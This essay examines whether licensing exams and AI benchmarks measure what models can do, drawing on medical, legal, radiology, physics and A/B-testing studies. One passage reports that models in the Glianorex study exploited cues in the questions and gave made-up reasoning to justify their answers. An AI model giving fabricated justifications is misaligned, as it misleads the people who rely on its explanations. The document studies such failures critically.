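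Language models acquire exam knowledge differently from people, so they may lack the other skills that people usually have when they pass. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) argues that there is "no compelling reason" to assume that exams serve the same purpose for models as for people. Decades of research shaped these exams, all of it on human candidates. In Poland, the language model Bielik did well on the multiple-choice questions but wrote a judgment that failed badly.

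A pass might overstate what a model can do in some jobs and understate it in others. A model can read a patient's entire record in seconds and doesn't get tired at the end of a night shift, and the exam tests neither.

Generalisation, the step from the score to knowledge of the whole field, is also less secure for models. Medical students who know how to treat one common heart condition usually know about the next one, because they followed the same syllabus. Models' strengths follow a less familiar pattern, as their failures in the law section of the Korean pharmacists' exam showed. A set of 280 questions chosen to represent what doctors know may not be a fair sample of what a model knows.

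### An exam about an imaginary organ

One way to find out what a score measures is to set an exam on which nobody can know the answers. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) did this in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* with a fictional organ, the Glianorex. A doctor wrote notes inventing its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the notes into a textbook of about 35,000 words, then wrote multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical exam, 488 in all. The researchers also had the questions translated into French.

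A range of models that had never seen the textbooks averaged 64% on the questions. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. Two doctors who tried a sample of 100 questions each got 27%, and said they had resorted to guesswork.

The organ is fictional, so the models can't have learned the answers in training and must have found them in the questions. Griot and colleagues conclude from further tests that the models often relied on shallow cues and test-taking strategies, and that some gave made-up reasoning to justify their choices. Two models with extra medical training scored higher than their base models in English but not in French. Real medical knowledge couldn't have helped, so the improvement probably came from familiarity with how English exam questions are written.

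How far this undermines a real exam score depends on how high the score is. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and gets 64% of the others right from cues. Its score is then:

k + 0.64 × (1 − k)

| Exam score | Share known, if the model guesses the rest at random | Share known, if it gets 64% of the rest from cues |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 47% | none |
| 75% | 67% | 31% |
| 95% | 93% | 86% |

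A model that knew none of the material could reach the usual 60% pass mark by using cues in the questions. A model that scores 75% might know less than a third of the material. The strongest models now score 95% on medical exams. Cues make little difference at that level, and a model must know most of the answers to reach it.

The last column is close to a worst case, because language models wrote the fictional questions and may have left clues that other language models can easily detect. Professional exam writers edit out such clues and test their questions on real candidates. The experiment therefore casts much more doubt on the narrow passes of 2023 than on recent scores near the maximum.

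### Changing the questions

Another approach is to alter real exam questions in ways that shouldn't matter to someone who understands the subject. Griot and colleagues describe several such experiments. Swapping generic and brand names for drugs lowered scores by up to 10%. In the MedFuzz experiment, researchers led models into wrong answers by breaking assumptions that exam questions normally rely on. Models also struggled to recognise when no option was correct, or when a question left out information they needed.

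Larger models cope better with such changes than smaller ones. However, all eight models tested on five benchmarks drawn from licensing exams did badly when no option was right. This matters for practice because a doctor isn't given four possible diagnoses and guaranteed that one is correct. But the test isn't quite fair to the models, because an exam tells candidates that one answer is correct, and a human who believed this would also pick the least bad option. Without human results on the same altered questions, nobody can tell how much of the failure is specific to models.

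Training can also raise exam scores without improving much else. Griot and colleagues compare two medical models. Meerkat-7B, trained largely on exam-style questions, beat its base model by 18.6% on medical benchmarks. Meditron-7B, trained on a considerably larger and better collection of clinical text, gained only 4%. A medical student who learned only from practice questions would have the same problem, but would not be allowed to graduate.

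### From exam questions to patients' records

Alaa and colleagues tested extrapolation directly by evaluating seven models on both exam questions and notes from real cases. The questions came from MedQA, the most common benchmark in the 100 most cited papers on medical language models. For each question, they took the correct answer, a drug or a diagnosis, and searched a large academic hospital's records for 10 notes in which a doctor had included it in the assessment or treatment plan.

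If exam questions predicted practice perfectly, a model that answered a question correctly would also get the matching cases right. The table gives the results as percentages. The last column is calculated from the other three, assuming every question had 10 matching notes, and rounding could change its values by a few percentage points.

| Model | Correct on MedQA | Correct on all notes | Notes matching questions it got right | Notes matching questions it got wrong |
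|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75 | 36 | 45 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | 71 | 28 | 29 | 26 |
| JSL MedLlama | 61 | 37 | 49 | 18 |
| Chimera Llama | 60 | 45 | 48 | 40 |
| Biomerge | 57 | 36 | 49 | 19 |
| Llama 3 | 54 | 48 | 56 | 39 |
| Orpomed | 49 | 24 | 38 | 11 |

Every model did worse on the notes. The order also changed almost completely. Llama 3 came sixth of seven on the exam questions and first on the notes, and across all seven models the two rankings are essentially unrelated. A hospital that chose the model with the highest exam score would have chosen PMY MedLlama, which got only 36% of the notes right. (Alaa and colleagues write that GPT-4 had the best exam score, but their own figures put it second.)

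They also conclude that a correct exam answer is little guide to performance on the matching cases, because accuracy on those cases is only slightly higher than on all the notes. That comparison understates the exam's usefulness, because the notes matching correct answers make up a large part of all the notes, so the two figures can't differ by much. The last two columns give a better comparison: four of the seven models were more than twice as likely to get a case right if they had answered the exam question correctly. For those models, the answers to individual questions were a reasonable guide to which cases they could handle, even though the overall score was a poor guide to how many.

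Some of the drop comes from the format. Unlike the notes, MedQA lists possible answers, and the models' exam scores fell when the researchers added more options. GPT-4 often gave no answer to the notes, so its 28% may reflect caution more than ignorance. Matching cases by drug or diagnosis is crude, as the researchers acknowledge, since two patients on the same drug may have little else in common. All seven models are now old, and newer ones would surely score higher on both tests, but the two rankings might not agree any better.

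The exam also differs from the records in content. MedQA has too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment. Its patient descriptions include only what a candidate needs to answer the question, while real notes contain a lot of detail, much of it irrelevant. Alaa and colleagues suggest that this could explain the poor results, because irrelevant detail easily distracts language models.

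Even working from a hospital note is easier than assessing a patient, because a doctor has already asked the questions, carried out the examination and decided what was worth writing down. Members of the public who consult a model have to do that work themselves, and someone who doesn't know that jaw pain can be a sign of a heart attack may not mention it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites a paper by Bean, Payne and colleagues that states its conclusion in its title, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*.

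### The decision at the end

The last step in Kane's chain is the decision, in this case whether to grant a licence. A medical licence lets a newly qualified doctor treat almost any condition, but it requires a degree and supervised training as well as an exam, and a board can withdraw it if the doctor turns out to be dangerous. A model that has only passed the exam has therefore met one of several requirements.

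Hospitals, law firms and members of the public have to decide how far to rely on the models in these studies, not whether to license them. They need less evidence to rely on a model for a narrow task than for a broad one. A high score on a recent exam is decent evidence that a model can help a medical student revise, because the student's task closely resembles the exam. It is weaker evidence that the model can suggest diagnoses from hospital notes, and weaker still that it can manage a patient's treatment alone.

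Wrongly licensing a model could also harm more people than wrongly licensing a doctor. An incompetent doctor harms the patients of one practice, and colleagues may notice, whereas a hospital chain that adopts a flawed model exposes all its patients to the same flaw at once. But engineers can test a model on thousands of cases before anyone relies on it, which no medical board could ask of a graduate. An authority that licensed models would therefore have little reason to settle for the evidence it accepts from people.

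### In defence of exams

Exams are still a reasonable place to start. Every candidate or model gets the same questions and is graded against the same answer key, which isn't true of most demonstrations of what AI can do. Professionals write the questions, and because candidates have a strong incentive to cheat, exam boards keep the questions secret or write new ones each year. A benchmark made from old questions loses some of that protection.

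Exams are also cheap, and any laboratory can reuse the questions. A trial with real patients needs a hospital, doctors' time and ethical approval, which most researchers can't arrange. Despite their criticism, Alaa and colleagues expect benchmarks to remain the easiest way to test new models. They argue that simulated conversations with patients, a popular alternative, are also constructed tests, and that someone would have to check whether those predict practice too. They propose that hospitals run the check on their own records and publish only the results, so that patients' data stay in the hospital.

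Gray and colleagues found that the obvious replacement for an exam, the judgment of people who have watched the candidate work, did worse than the exam. That is a reason to doubt proposals to evaluate models by asking experts for their impressions.

Failing an exam is often more informative than passing one, because a model can hardly apply knowledge it lacks, but it may pass without being able to apply what it knows. When the models had missed an exam question, they got between 9% and 40% of the matching cases in the hospital records right. A model can also fail because the software couldn't read its answers, but researchers can find these failures by looking at the answers. If the answers are readable and wrong, a hospital has a good reason to reject the model before any patient is involved.

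## Can a licensing exam show how close a model is to top practitioners?

To measure how far a model is from the best doctors or lawyers, a researcher needs their scores on the same exam. Licensing authorities rarely have those scores, because they normally test people once, before their careers begin. A few researchers have given working professionals an exam or followed doctors who had to retake one. The professionals often did badly, and some did worse than beginners.

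### What practitioners score

Steven Foster, who prepares students for the bar exam at Oklahoma City University School of Law, had 16 practising lawyers take a simulated version of the exam's multiple-choice half for *Does the Multistate Bar Exam Validly Measure Attorney Competence?* (2021). None passed. Chomsky, a law professor, reports in *Poorly designed to serve [its] purpose* that the best lawyer answered 52% of the questions correctly and most scored far lower.

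Students average 68% on this half of the exam, and GPT-4 got 75.7% when Katz and colleagues tested it. The best lawyer in the group may have known little more than a third of the answers. Each question has four options, so a candidate who knew 36% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 52% on average.

Sixteen people are too few to represent a profession, and these were not necessarily its strongest members. But if 30% of practising lawyers could pass, there would be only about a 1 in 300 chance that everyone in a random group of 16 would fail.

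Family doctors in the United States did better, perhaps because they knew a test was coming. Their specialty board was the first to require recertification. *Performances of family practice diplomates on successive mandatory recertification examinations* (1993) followed 1,944 doctors who first certified in the 1970s and recertified every six years up to 1991. Their scores fell significantly at each recertification. Their ranking seems to have stayed mostly the same, since a doctor's latest score was the best predictor of the next one.

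The study included only doctors who passed each time. The decline across the whole profession was probably steeper, since some doctors must have failed or given up their certificates.

The third study compares people at different stages of one career. Interventional radiologists treat patients with fine instruments guided by X-rays and other scans. In *GPT-4o's competency in answering the simulated written European Board of Interventional Radiology*, Ebel, Ehrengut and colleagues (2024) gave three sets of 50 questions to four people who had no time to prepare. One set came from preparation material from the society that runs the exam. GPT-4o wrote the other two, one for medical students and one for exam candidates. The pass mark for each set was 25 correct answers.

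| | Official preparation questions | GPT-4o's student questions | GPT-4o's candidate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate holder | 74% | 88% | 66% |
| Consultant | 50% | 92% | 48% |
| Resident | 42% | 82% | 44% |
| Medical student | 46% | 84% | 32% |

The consultant had completed training in the specialty but barely passed the official questions, with only two more correct answers than the student. With 50 questions, the standard error at this level is about 3.5 correct answers, so scores on that set cannot distinguish between the consultant, the resident and the student.

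Only the certificate holder was clearly ahead. That person had taken the real exam four years earlier, in 2020, so part of the 24-point lead over the consultant may come from having studied for it rather than from being better at the job. Nobody can separate the two explanations with only one person at each stage.

### Does the exam miss their expertise?

Chomsky concludes that an exam that practising lawyers regularly fail is not a reasonable test of minimum competence. On this view, the 16 lawyers may have been good at their work, and their scores reflect how little the exam resembles that work.

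The bar exam requires candidates to recall hundreds of detailed rules without books. Practising lawyers remember the main principles and look up the details, partly to check that the law hasn't changed. According to Chomsky, new lawyers and their supervisors repeatedly told researchers that relying on memory was the surest way to make mistakes. An article in Delaware Lawyer (2022) says that most lawyers soon forget most of the rules they memorised for the exam. The multiple-choice half allows 1.8 minutes per question, and it would be careless for a lawyer to answer a client's question that fast from memory.

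In *Enhancing the Validity and Fairness of Lawyer Licensing*, Merritt, Curcio and Kaufman (2024) say that current bar exams test fewer than half of the twelve "building blocks" of minimum competence that focus groups identified. The exams give no points for negotiating skill, so a lawyer who became an excellent negotiator over twenty years would not score higher for it.

Chomsky, like Merritt and colleagues, wants states to offer other routes to a licence, so they all have a reason to emphasise the exam's faults. But Dena Sonbol, who defends the exam in a companion piece to Chomsky's, agrees with part of the criticism, writing that the multiple-choice half demands much deeper knowledge of its subjects than many lawyers need in practice.

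Specialisation makes the problem worse. The multiple-choice half covers seven subjects, and few lawyers practise in all of them. Suppose a lawyer scores 95% in one subject and 45% in each of the other six. If every subject has the same number of questions, the lawyer's total is 52%, the same as the best score in Foster's study. An examiner who saw only the total couldn't distinguish this lawyer from someone who scored 52% in every subject.

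The study of family doctors suggests a similar explanation for their falling scores. Half of the recertification exam covered the whole breadth of family medicine, while a doctor's practice may narrow over the years. The study leaves this possibility for others to investigate, and the scores could also have fallen because the doctors studied less each time.

The earlier people specialise, the more time they have to forget what they learned outside their specialty. This makes it harder to use a general licensing exam to compare a model with top practitioners, because the people who receive a profession's hardest cases are usually specialists. A heart surgeon with thirty years' experience might score lower on a general medical exam than a recent graduate, but would still be far better at heart surgery.

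### The intermediate effect

Psychologists have found in controlled experiments that people partway through their training outperform both beginners and experts on some tasks. This is called the intermediate effect.

In the best-known experiment, Schmidt and Boshuizen (1993, *On the origin of intermediate effects in clinical case recall*) gave 120 people a 270-word description of a patient with an acute infection of a heart valve. The participants were 24 specialists in internal medicine, 72 medical students in their second, fourth or sixth year, and 24 first-year students of other health subjects, who served as laypeople. They read the case for three and a half minutes, 75 seconds or 30 seconds, then wrote down everything they could remember, gave a diagnosis and explained what was happening in the patient's body.

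The internists gave the most accurate diagnoses. But among those who had three and a half minutes to read, the medical students recalled significantly more of the case than the internists, who recalled even less than the laypeople. This disadvantage disappeared among those who had only 30 seconds. The students remembered far less, while the internists' recall didn't change significantly and was about as good as the sixth-year students'.

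Schmidt and Boshuizen explain this by what they call knowledge encapsulation. A student works through the symptoms one at a time and connects each to the biology behind it, which is slow but leaves a detailed memory. After seeing many patients, a doctor groups the same symptoms under a single concept. "Septic condition", for example, covers 26 pieces of information in the text. The internists used five times as many of these concepts as the sixth-year students. Their explanations were also shorter. One fourth-year student's explanation had 42 statements, while that of an internist with 11 years' experience had 10.

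An exam that gave a point for each detail would therefore have ranked the students above the doctors who were better at diagnosing the patient. This supports criticism like Chomsky's, because it shows that people can lose marks on a test for thinking like experts.

However, the effect has proved unreliable. In *A failure to reproduce the intermediate effect in clinical case recall*, Van de Wiel, Schmidt and Boshuizen (1998) repeated most of the experiment with four cases. Recall rose steadily with expertise, because the experts wrote down much more than before. Van de Wiel and colleagues couldn't explain why, but concluded that experts can represent a case either in summary or in detail. The original study had only eight people from each group at each reading time, so chance could have affected its results. But Eberhard, Klomp and colleagues (2009) found the effect again in dentistry. Fifth-year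 students recalled more than experts did, although diagnoses became more accurate with experience.

The instructions may matter more for experts than for students. In *Inducing Expertise Shifts in Clinical Case* (Wimmers, Schmidt and colleagues, 2005), instructions that prompted people to analyse a case in more detail changed how much experts recalled but made no difference to students. *Examining the stability of experts' clinical case processing* (2005) set out to test another possibility, that experts are less motivated to write down everything they remember. Busy professionals who agree to take a long exam with nothing at stake may also lack motivation.

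The intermediate effect is also weaker evidence about specialisation than it first appears. Rikers, Schmidt and Boshuizen (2000), in *Knowledge encapsulation and the intermediate effect*, gave doctors cases from outside their specialties, and the doctors processed them in essentially the same way as cases in their own field. A specialist who has forgotten facts from the rest of medicine may still approach a case outside their specialty like an expert, but a multiple-choice exam would mostly detect the forgotten facts.

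Candidates in licensing exams often have to give a diagnosis or the next step in treatment, but they don't have to recite a case from memory. In these experiments, the experts gave better diagnoses. The research shows that experts can lose points on detail, but not that they would fail a medical exam.

### Or have they lost knowledge they need?

The other explanation for low scores is that experienced professionals have lost general knowledge, some of which matters. A divorce lawyer who has forgotten criminal law can look it up, but only after noticing that a client's problem involves a crime.

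In *Do We Need a Bar Exam . . . ?*, Friedman (2022) argues for testing lawyers throughout their careers, and asks why competent lawyers who have already passed the exam would be unable to pass it again. The main example is Dennis Hawver, a Kansas lawyer who had practised for nearly thirty years when he defended a man in a capital murder trial in 2005. Hawver had a general trial practice but no experience of capital cases. He told the jury that his client was a professional drug dealer, failed to present evidence of an alibi and argued that the killer should be executed. The jury sentenced his client to death. The courts eventually overturned the conviction, but Hawver kept his licence until 2014.

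Friedman also shows that discipline becomes more common later in lawyers' careers. Illinois disciplined 531 lawyers between 2015 and 2019. Lawyers with at least thirty years in practice made up about 27% of the state's lawyers but 43% of those disciplined. Those with less than five years' experience made up 11% of the profession but 1% of those disciplined.

These figures show that a pass at 25 doesn't guarantee good work at 60, but they are poor evidence that the cause is forgetting the exam syllabus. In a Connecticut study that Friedman describes, failures of communication and diligence accounted for 38% of the rule violations behind sanctions, and lawyers rarely fail to return calls because they have forgotten the rule. Friedman argues for retesting partly because preparing for an exam takes self-discipline, so a failure might identify lawyers who are no longer coping. Hawver's conduct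 doesn't look like a memory problem either, since a lawyer can know not to recommend a client's execution without memorising a rule.

The case for taking lost knowledge seriously is stronger in medicine, because studies have found slightly fewer deaths among patients whose doctors had higher exam scores. But those scores came from early in the doctors' careers, so the studies don't show what happens to patients when a doctor's knowledge fades.

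Choosing between the two explanations would require knowing how good Foster's 16 lawyers were at their jobs. Merritt and colleagues point out that licensed professions have few, if any, independent measures of competence. Anyone can test a bathroom scale with a standard weight, they note, but the legal profession has no standard unit of competence. Without one, a low score could reflect either a flaw in the exam or a lack of competence in the lawyer.

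Both explanations are probably partly true. Lawyers have forgotten a great deal, and most of it is easy to look up, but some of it would help them spot problems outside their field. Which explanation matters more makes little difference to a comparison with AI. A model that beats Foster's lawyers can recall more of the syllabus than they do, but the scores don't show how well either would handle a case.

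### Why exams are imprecise at the top

Top practitioners could revise for several months before taking the exam, which would deal with most of the forgetting. Their scores might still be of little use, because examiners design licensing exams to be most precise near the pass mark and check their work there too. In 2015, American bar examiners added civil procedure to the multiple-choice section. According to The Bar Examiner's *Bar Exam Q&A*, they calculated scores with and without the new questions and found differences of no more than 0.2 points across the range where states set their pass marks. Examiners have less reason to worry about precision at higher scores, because no pass or fail decision depends on whether a candidate gets 180 or 185.

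The Rasch model, which British examiners used to equate their medical exams, shows how quickly precision falls. It gives the chance P that a candidate will answer a question correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7.

A question is most informative about people who have an even chance of answering it correctly. If someone is almost certain to get it right, a correct answer reveals very little. In the Rasch model, the information from one question is P(1 − P), where P is the candidate's probability of answering correctly. This is highest, at 0.25, when P is 50%, and falls towards zero as P approaches 100%. The test information is the sum of P(1 − P) over all the questions, and the standard error of a candidate's estimated ability is approximately 1 divided by the square root of that sum.

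Suppose a hypothetical exam has 200 equally hard questions. A candidate with a 60% chance of answering each one correctly provides 200 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48 units of information, so the standard error is 1/√48, or about 0.14. The table compares this candidate with three much stronger ones.

| Ability minus question difficulty | Expected score out of 200 | Standard error of ability | Rise in estimated ability from one more correct answer |
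|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 120 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 190.5 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 196.4 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 198.7 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Near the pass mark, one more unit of ability raises the expected score from 120 to about 161. A one-unit difference in ability there is more than four times its standard error, so examiners can be confident that it's real. Between abilities 4 and 5, the same improvement adds about two correct answers. The difference in ability is then about the same size as its standard error, and the weaker candidate could easily score higher.

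The strongest candidates differ in ability more than their scores suggest. Someone at ability 3 would make nine or ten mistakes, while someone at ability 5 would make one or two. The first person's error rate is seven times the second's, but their scores differ by only four percentage points.

A perfect score is even harder to interpret. A candidate at ability 5 would get all 200 questions right about 26% of the time, and that probability keeps rising with ability, so the Rasch model can't produce a finite ability estimate for a perfect scorer.

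The scores of the four people in the radiology study show a ceiling effect, though the sample is very small. On the questions for exam candidates, their scores ranged from 32% to 66%, and the certificate holder came first. On the easier student questions, they ranged from 82% to 92%, and the consultant beat the certificate holder. The easier questions left almost no room for the most qualified person to stand out. The Spanish specialty-training exams leave the strongest models equally little room.

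Harder questions would help distinguish candidates of high ability. If the examiners replaced 40 of the 200 questions with ones four units harder, the standard error at ability 4 would fall from 0.53 to 0.28, and the expected gap between abilities 4 and 5 would grow from two correct answers to eleven. The standard error near the pass mark would rise only slightly, from 0.14 to 0.16.

Licensing authorities have little reason to make this change. A borderline candidate would know the answer to only about one of the 40 harder questions. At the bar exam's pace, candidates would spend more than an hour on questions that most of them couldn't answer, and the authority would make no better decisions about whom to license.

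The Rasch model ignores guessing, which lets weak candidates score well above zero on a multiple-choice exam. It also assumes that the same questions are hard for everyone, which wasn't true of people and ChatGPT, so an AI model's estimated ability on this scale means less than a person's. But even without the Rasch model, an exam can't show much about the difference between two candidates who both answer almost every question correctly.

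### Wrong answer keys

Errors in the answer key become important when strong candidates make only a few mistakes. For example, if the key is wrong for four of the 200 questions, candidates who know the right answers lose those points.

| True ability | Expected score, correct key | Expected score, four wrong answers in key | Apparent ability with the faulty key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 190.5 | 186.7 | 2.6 |
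| 4 | 196.4 | 192.5 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 198.7 | 194.7 | 3.6 |

The real gap of one unit between the top two candidates shrinks to about 0.4. Someone who knew everything would score 196, which corresponds to an ability of only 3.9. The best candidate now scores lower than the second-best would with a correct key, so a researcher comparing results from two versions of the exam could rank the two candidates in the wrong order. A borderline candidate would lose two or three points out of 120, which could matter to that person but would change their estimated ability by only about 0.05.

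An error rate of 2% is plausible for a benchmark. In KMMLU, the older Korean benchmark, about 7.7% of the questions had errors, though not all of these were wrong keys. Professionally written exams should have far fewer errors. The 740 questions that GPT-4o wrote for the radiology study also had far fewer. Ebel and colleagues judged only two of them faulty, one because it had more than one correct option and the other because the key gave a wrong answer. But even one wrong key in 200 questions would raise the average number of apparent mistakes by someone at ability 5 from 1.3 to 2.3.

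An error in the answer key can also favour a model over an expert. If the published questions and answers were in the model's training data, it might repeat the official wrong answer and receive a point, while an expert who worked out the right answer would receive none. Near the top of the scale, four such points could make the model appear better than the expert.

### What a missing expert score hides

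Suppose that the exam is fair, the key is correct and a model has scored well above the pass mark. A simple ratio shows how far it has come from the pass mark towards the level of the experts:

(model's score − pass mark) / (experts' score − pass mark)

A ratio of 0 means the model only just passed, 1 means it matched the experts, and anything above 1 means it outscored them. The table shows the ratio for a model that scores 80% on an exam with a pass mark of 60%.

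| Experts' score | Calculation | Ratio | Position of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 / 40 | 0.5 | Halfway to the experts |
| 85% | 20 / 25 | 0.8 | Most of the way there |
| 75% | 20 / 15 | 1.33 | Ahead of the experts |

Most exam benchmarks report only the model's score and the pass mark, so readers can't tell whether the model is behind top experts or ahead of them. Suppose the pass mark is 60% and the model scores 80%. A reader who assumes that experts would get everything right will conclude that the model is only halfway from the pass mark to the experts' level, even if experts would score 75% and the model is ahead. A reader who takes the pass mark for the experts' level will think that the model is 20 points ahead of them, even if experts would score 100% and the model is 20 points behind.

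The ratio also depends on who counts as an expert. On the invented exam for harbour pilots, the pass mark was 120 out of 200 and Model A scored 150. The five best pilots averaged 184, which gives Model A a ratio of 30/64, or 0.47. Ordinary working pilots averaged 128, which gives it a ratio of 30/8, or 3.75. A company selling Model A could truthfully publish the larger figure as a comparison with licensed professionals.

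The radiology study has enough data to calculate this ratio. GPT-4o answered 67% of the full set of 370 preparation questions correctly, 17 points above the 50% pass mark. The certificate holder, used here as the expert, scored 74%, or 24 points above it, which gives a ratio of 17/24, or 0.71. But the certificate holder answered only 50 questions, so the 95% range for their true accuracy is about 62% to 86%. The ratio would be 1.4 at the low end of that range and 0.5 at the high end. The study therefore can't show whether GPT-4o was well behind this specialist or well ahead, let alone how it compared with specialists in general.

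If the consultant is used as the expert, the ratio is undefined. The consultant scored exactly the pass mark, 50%, so the calculation would divide by zero.

If the pass mark on the exam Foster's lawyers took were equivalent to 60% correct, the best lawyer would be eight points below it and GPT-4, with 75.7%, nearly 16 points above it. The ratio would be about −2. A negative ratio normally means that the model failed, but here it would mean that GPT-4 passed and the lawyer didn't. The calculation works only when the experts score clearly above the pass mark, and practitioners who haven't revised for the exam may not.

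Even with a reliable expert score, percentages can make a model look closer to the experts than it is. Suppose the pass mark is 60%, a model scores 95% and experts score 98%. The model makes two and a half times as many mistakes as the experts, yet it has covered 35 of the 38 percentage points between the pass mark and the expert score, a ratio of 0.92. On the Rasch scale, with equally hard questions, the three scores correspond to abilities of 0.41, 2.94 and 3.89, and the ratio falls to 0.73.

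## What happens when experts are measured on the same tasks?

A few AI benchmarks include a score for experts on the same tasks as the models, which licensing exams lack. The earliest of these benchmarks derived the expert score from exam results, without testing any experts.

The best-known estimate comes from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), where Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They estimated that experts would answer 89.8% correctly. For questions from real exams, they used the accuracy of candidates at the 95th percentile, which was about 87% for the American medical licensing exam. Where they had no such data, they made an educated guess. The only people they tested were online workers without specialist training, who averaged 34.5%.

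*AGIEval* (Zhong, Cui and colleagues, 2023), a collection of questions from entrance and qualifying exams, lists an average score and a "human top" score for each exam. On the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools, the top score is 91%. This score represents strong applicants who haven't yet studied law.

*Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (Liévin, Hother and colleagues) gives two human scores for MedQA, 60% for a pass and 87% for an expert. Listing them separately was an improvement because readers could place a model between the two. But 87% is also the MMLU figure for a strong licensing candidate, so the "expert" is probably someone who did very well on the exam rather than an experienced doctor. The strongest models now score about 95% on medical exams, so 87% no longer works as an upper reference point.

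### Questions with one right answer

Later researchers recruited working professionals. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 language models on questions about maintaining industrial equipment such as chillers and boilers. A typical question describes the sensor readings that set off an alert and asks which of four causes or repairs fits them best. The researchers generated the questions from 118 rules that experienced engineers had written. Nine engineering practitioners then answered a sample of 40 questions without looking anything up.

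The practitioners averaged 45%, and the best of them got 67.5%. The models averaged 56% on the same 40 questions. Seven models beat the best practitioner, and the top model got 80%, or 32 correct answers to the practitioner's 27. Someone with a true accuracy of 67.5% would get 32 or more right about 6% of the time, and the chance that at least one of 29 such people would do so is much higher. De Silva and colleagues found that no model was significantly ahead of the best practitioner, though six were significantly ahead of the average one.

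These nine people were not at the top of their profession. Most of them monitored equipment and passed difficult faults to others. The engineers who wrote the rules had 10 to 15 years' experience and specialist certificates, which none of the nine held. The highest scorer claimed only "basic familiarity" with the field. The four who had worked directly with the main types of equipment in the test averaged 41.9%, slightly below the group average.

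De Silva and colleagues conclude that the questions require specialist knowledge that people don't pick up from ordinary work. That may be right, but no certified specialist took the test, and debatable official answers could produce much the same scores. All nine practitioners missed the same 12 of the 40 questions, even though the people who wrote the rules had rated those questions as entry-level. Nine people guessing at random among four options would all miss a given question about 7.5% of the time, or about three questions out of 40. With 12, the practitioners must have had some shared reason for preferring other answers. One possible reason is that some official answers are vague, such as "Larger AHU (air handling unit) problem".

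The top model answered 10 of those 12 questions correctly. It may be better than the practitioners at diagnosing faults, or better at matching answers to the wording of the question. Questions that most models got right tended to have answers that shared technical vocabulary with the readings. In a separate test, the researchers reversed the comparisons in the readings ("above 80 degrees" became "below 80 degrees") and added "None of the above" as an option. Claude Opus 4.6, the most accurate model on the full benchmark, still chose the original answer 63% of the time. The practitioners didn't take this version, so nobody knows how often they would have noticed the change.

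### When the experts are wrong

A benchmark that uses an expert's answer as the key gives the expert 100% by definition. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) shows why that can be a mistake. The researchers asked specialists in theoretical physics for the hardest problems they could think of with answers that are easy to check, impossible to guess and not yet published. Many contributors changed the conditions in one of their own recent papers and redid the calculation. One problem, for example, is to find the four-dimensional equivalent of a published result about black holes in five dimensions. It took one of the original paper's authors about a day. The researchers estimate that the few other people able to do it would have needed several days before AI agents existed.

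The table shows how many of the 50 problems each model solved. All the models could write and run programs.

| Model | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra's answers cost less than $3 each on average. Most models did about as well without web search, even though many of the problems rely on formulas that a human would have had to look up in specialist papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised much of the physics literature.

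When the researchers first graded the answers, Astra seemed to have made several more mistakes. They took these back to the specialists who had set the problems, and the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the corrections, Astra's answer was right in every case. On those problems, the model had been more accurate than the specialist, in the specialist's own field.

Chandra and colleagues don't give the exact number of faulty solutions. If there were four, for instance, the specialists' original answers would have scored 92%. Astra would have scored 90% with the uncorrected key, behind the specialists, but it scores 98% with the corrected key, ahead of them.

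The comparison isn't quite even. The specialists rechecked the solutions that disagreed with Astra's, so a mistake that both had made could have gone unnoticed. Some had also used AI tools to solve their problems. No physicist attempted all 50 problems, or could have, since each belongs to a narrow field. Still, the result strongly supports the researchers' conclusion that the best models now match world experts at well-defined calculations.

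Calculation comes late in a physicist's work, however. Someone first has to construct a theory, ask a good question about it and turn that question into something that can be calculated. Chandra and colleagues say that, in their experience, current models are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the first one proves too hard. They also find that models asked to suggest new problems dwell on details a physicist would find dull. The researchers admit they can't quantify these impressions.

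In some fields, experts may not be able to do the task at all. Web companies run A/B tests, which show two versions of a page to different visitors to see which gets more of them to buy or sign up. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) showed screenshots from 50 past tests to 15 practitioners, who had each run such tests for at least two years, and asked them which version had won. Every test had a statistically significant winner, and each side won half the time.

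The practitioners were right 48.5% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would be. They were right only slightly more often, 49.3% of the time, on the answers they felt surest about. A majority vote of all 15 picked the winner in 24 of the 50 tests.

But they agreed with one another much more often than chance would predict, with an average kappa of 0.53. Dooskin calculates how many independent opinions the group was worth. If n people's answers have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of opinions is:

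n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With 15 people and a correlation of 0.54, this is 15 / (1 + 14 × 0.54), or about 1.8. The practitioners apparently shared beliefs about what makes a good page, and those beliefs were unrelated to what customers did.

Researchers often use agreement among experts as the answer key when there is no better one. If Dooskin had done so here, a model that had learned the experts' beliefs from the web would have scored well and looked like an expert without being able to predict the winner. Language models do seem to have learned these beliefs. On a larger set of tests, two Gemini models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.74, but with the real outcomes at only about 0.2.

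The study doesn't directly compare models with practitioners, because no model answered the same 50 questions. It also comes from Squoosh, a company that sells AI predictions of A/B tests and benefits if human experts look bad. But Dooskin reports that the company's own system couldn't reliably pick winners either, unless it was allowed to skip uncertain cases. More than 200 professionals also did poorly in an earlier contest to predict the results of eight tests. They averaged 2.3 correct, and none got the six needed for a prize. Beating experts on a task like this would be useful to a web company, but it would be weak evidence that a model was highly skilled.

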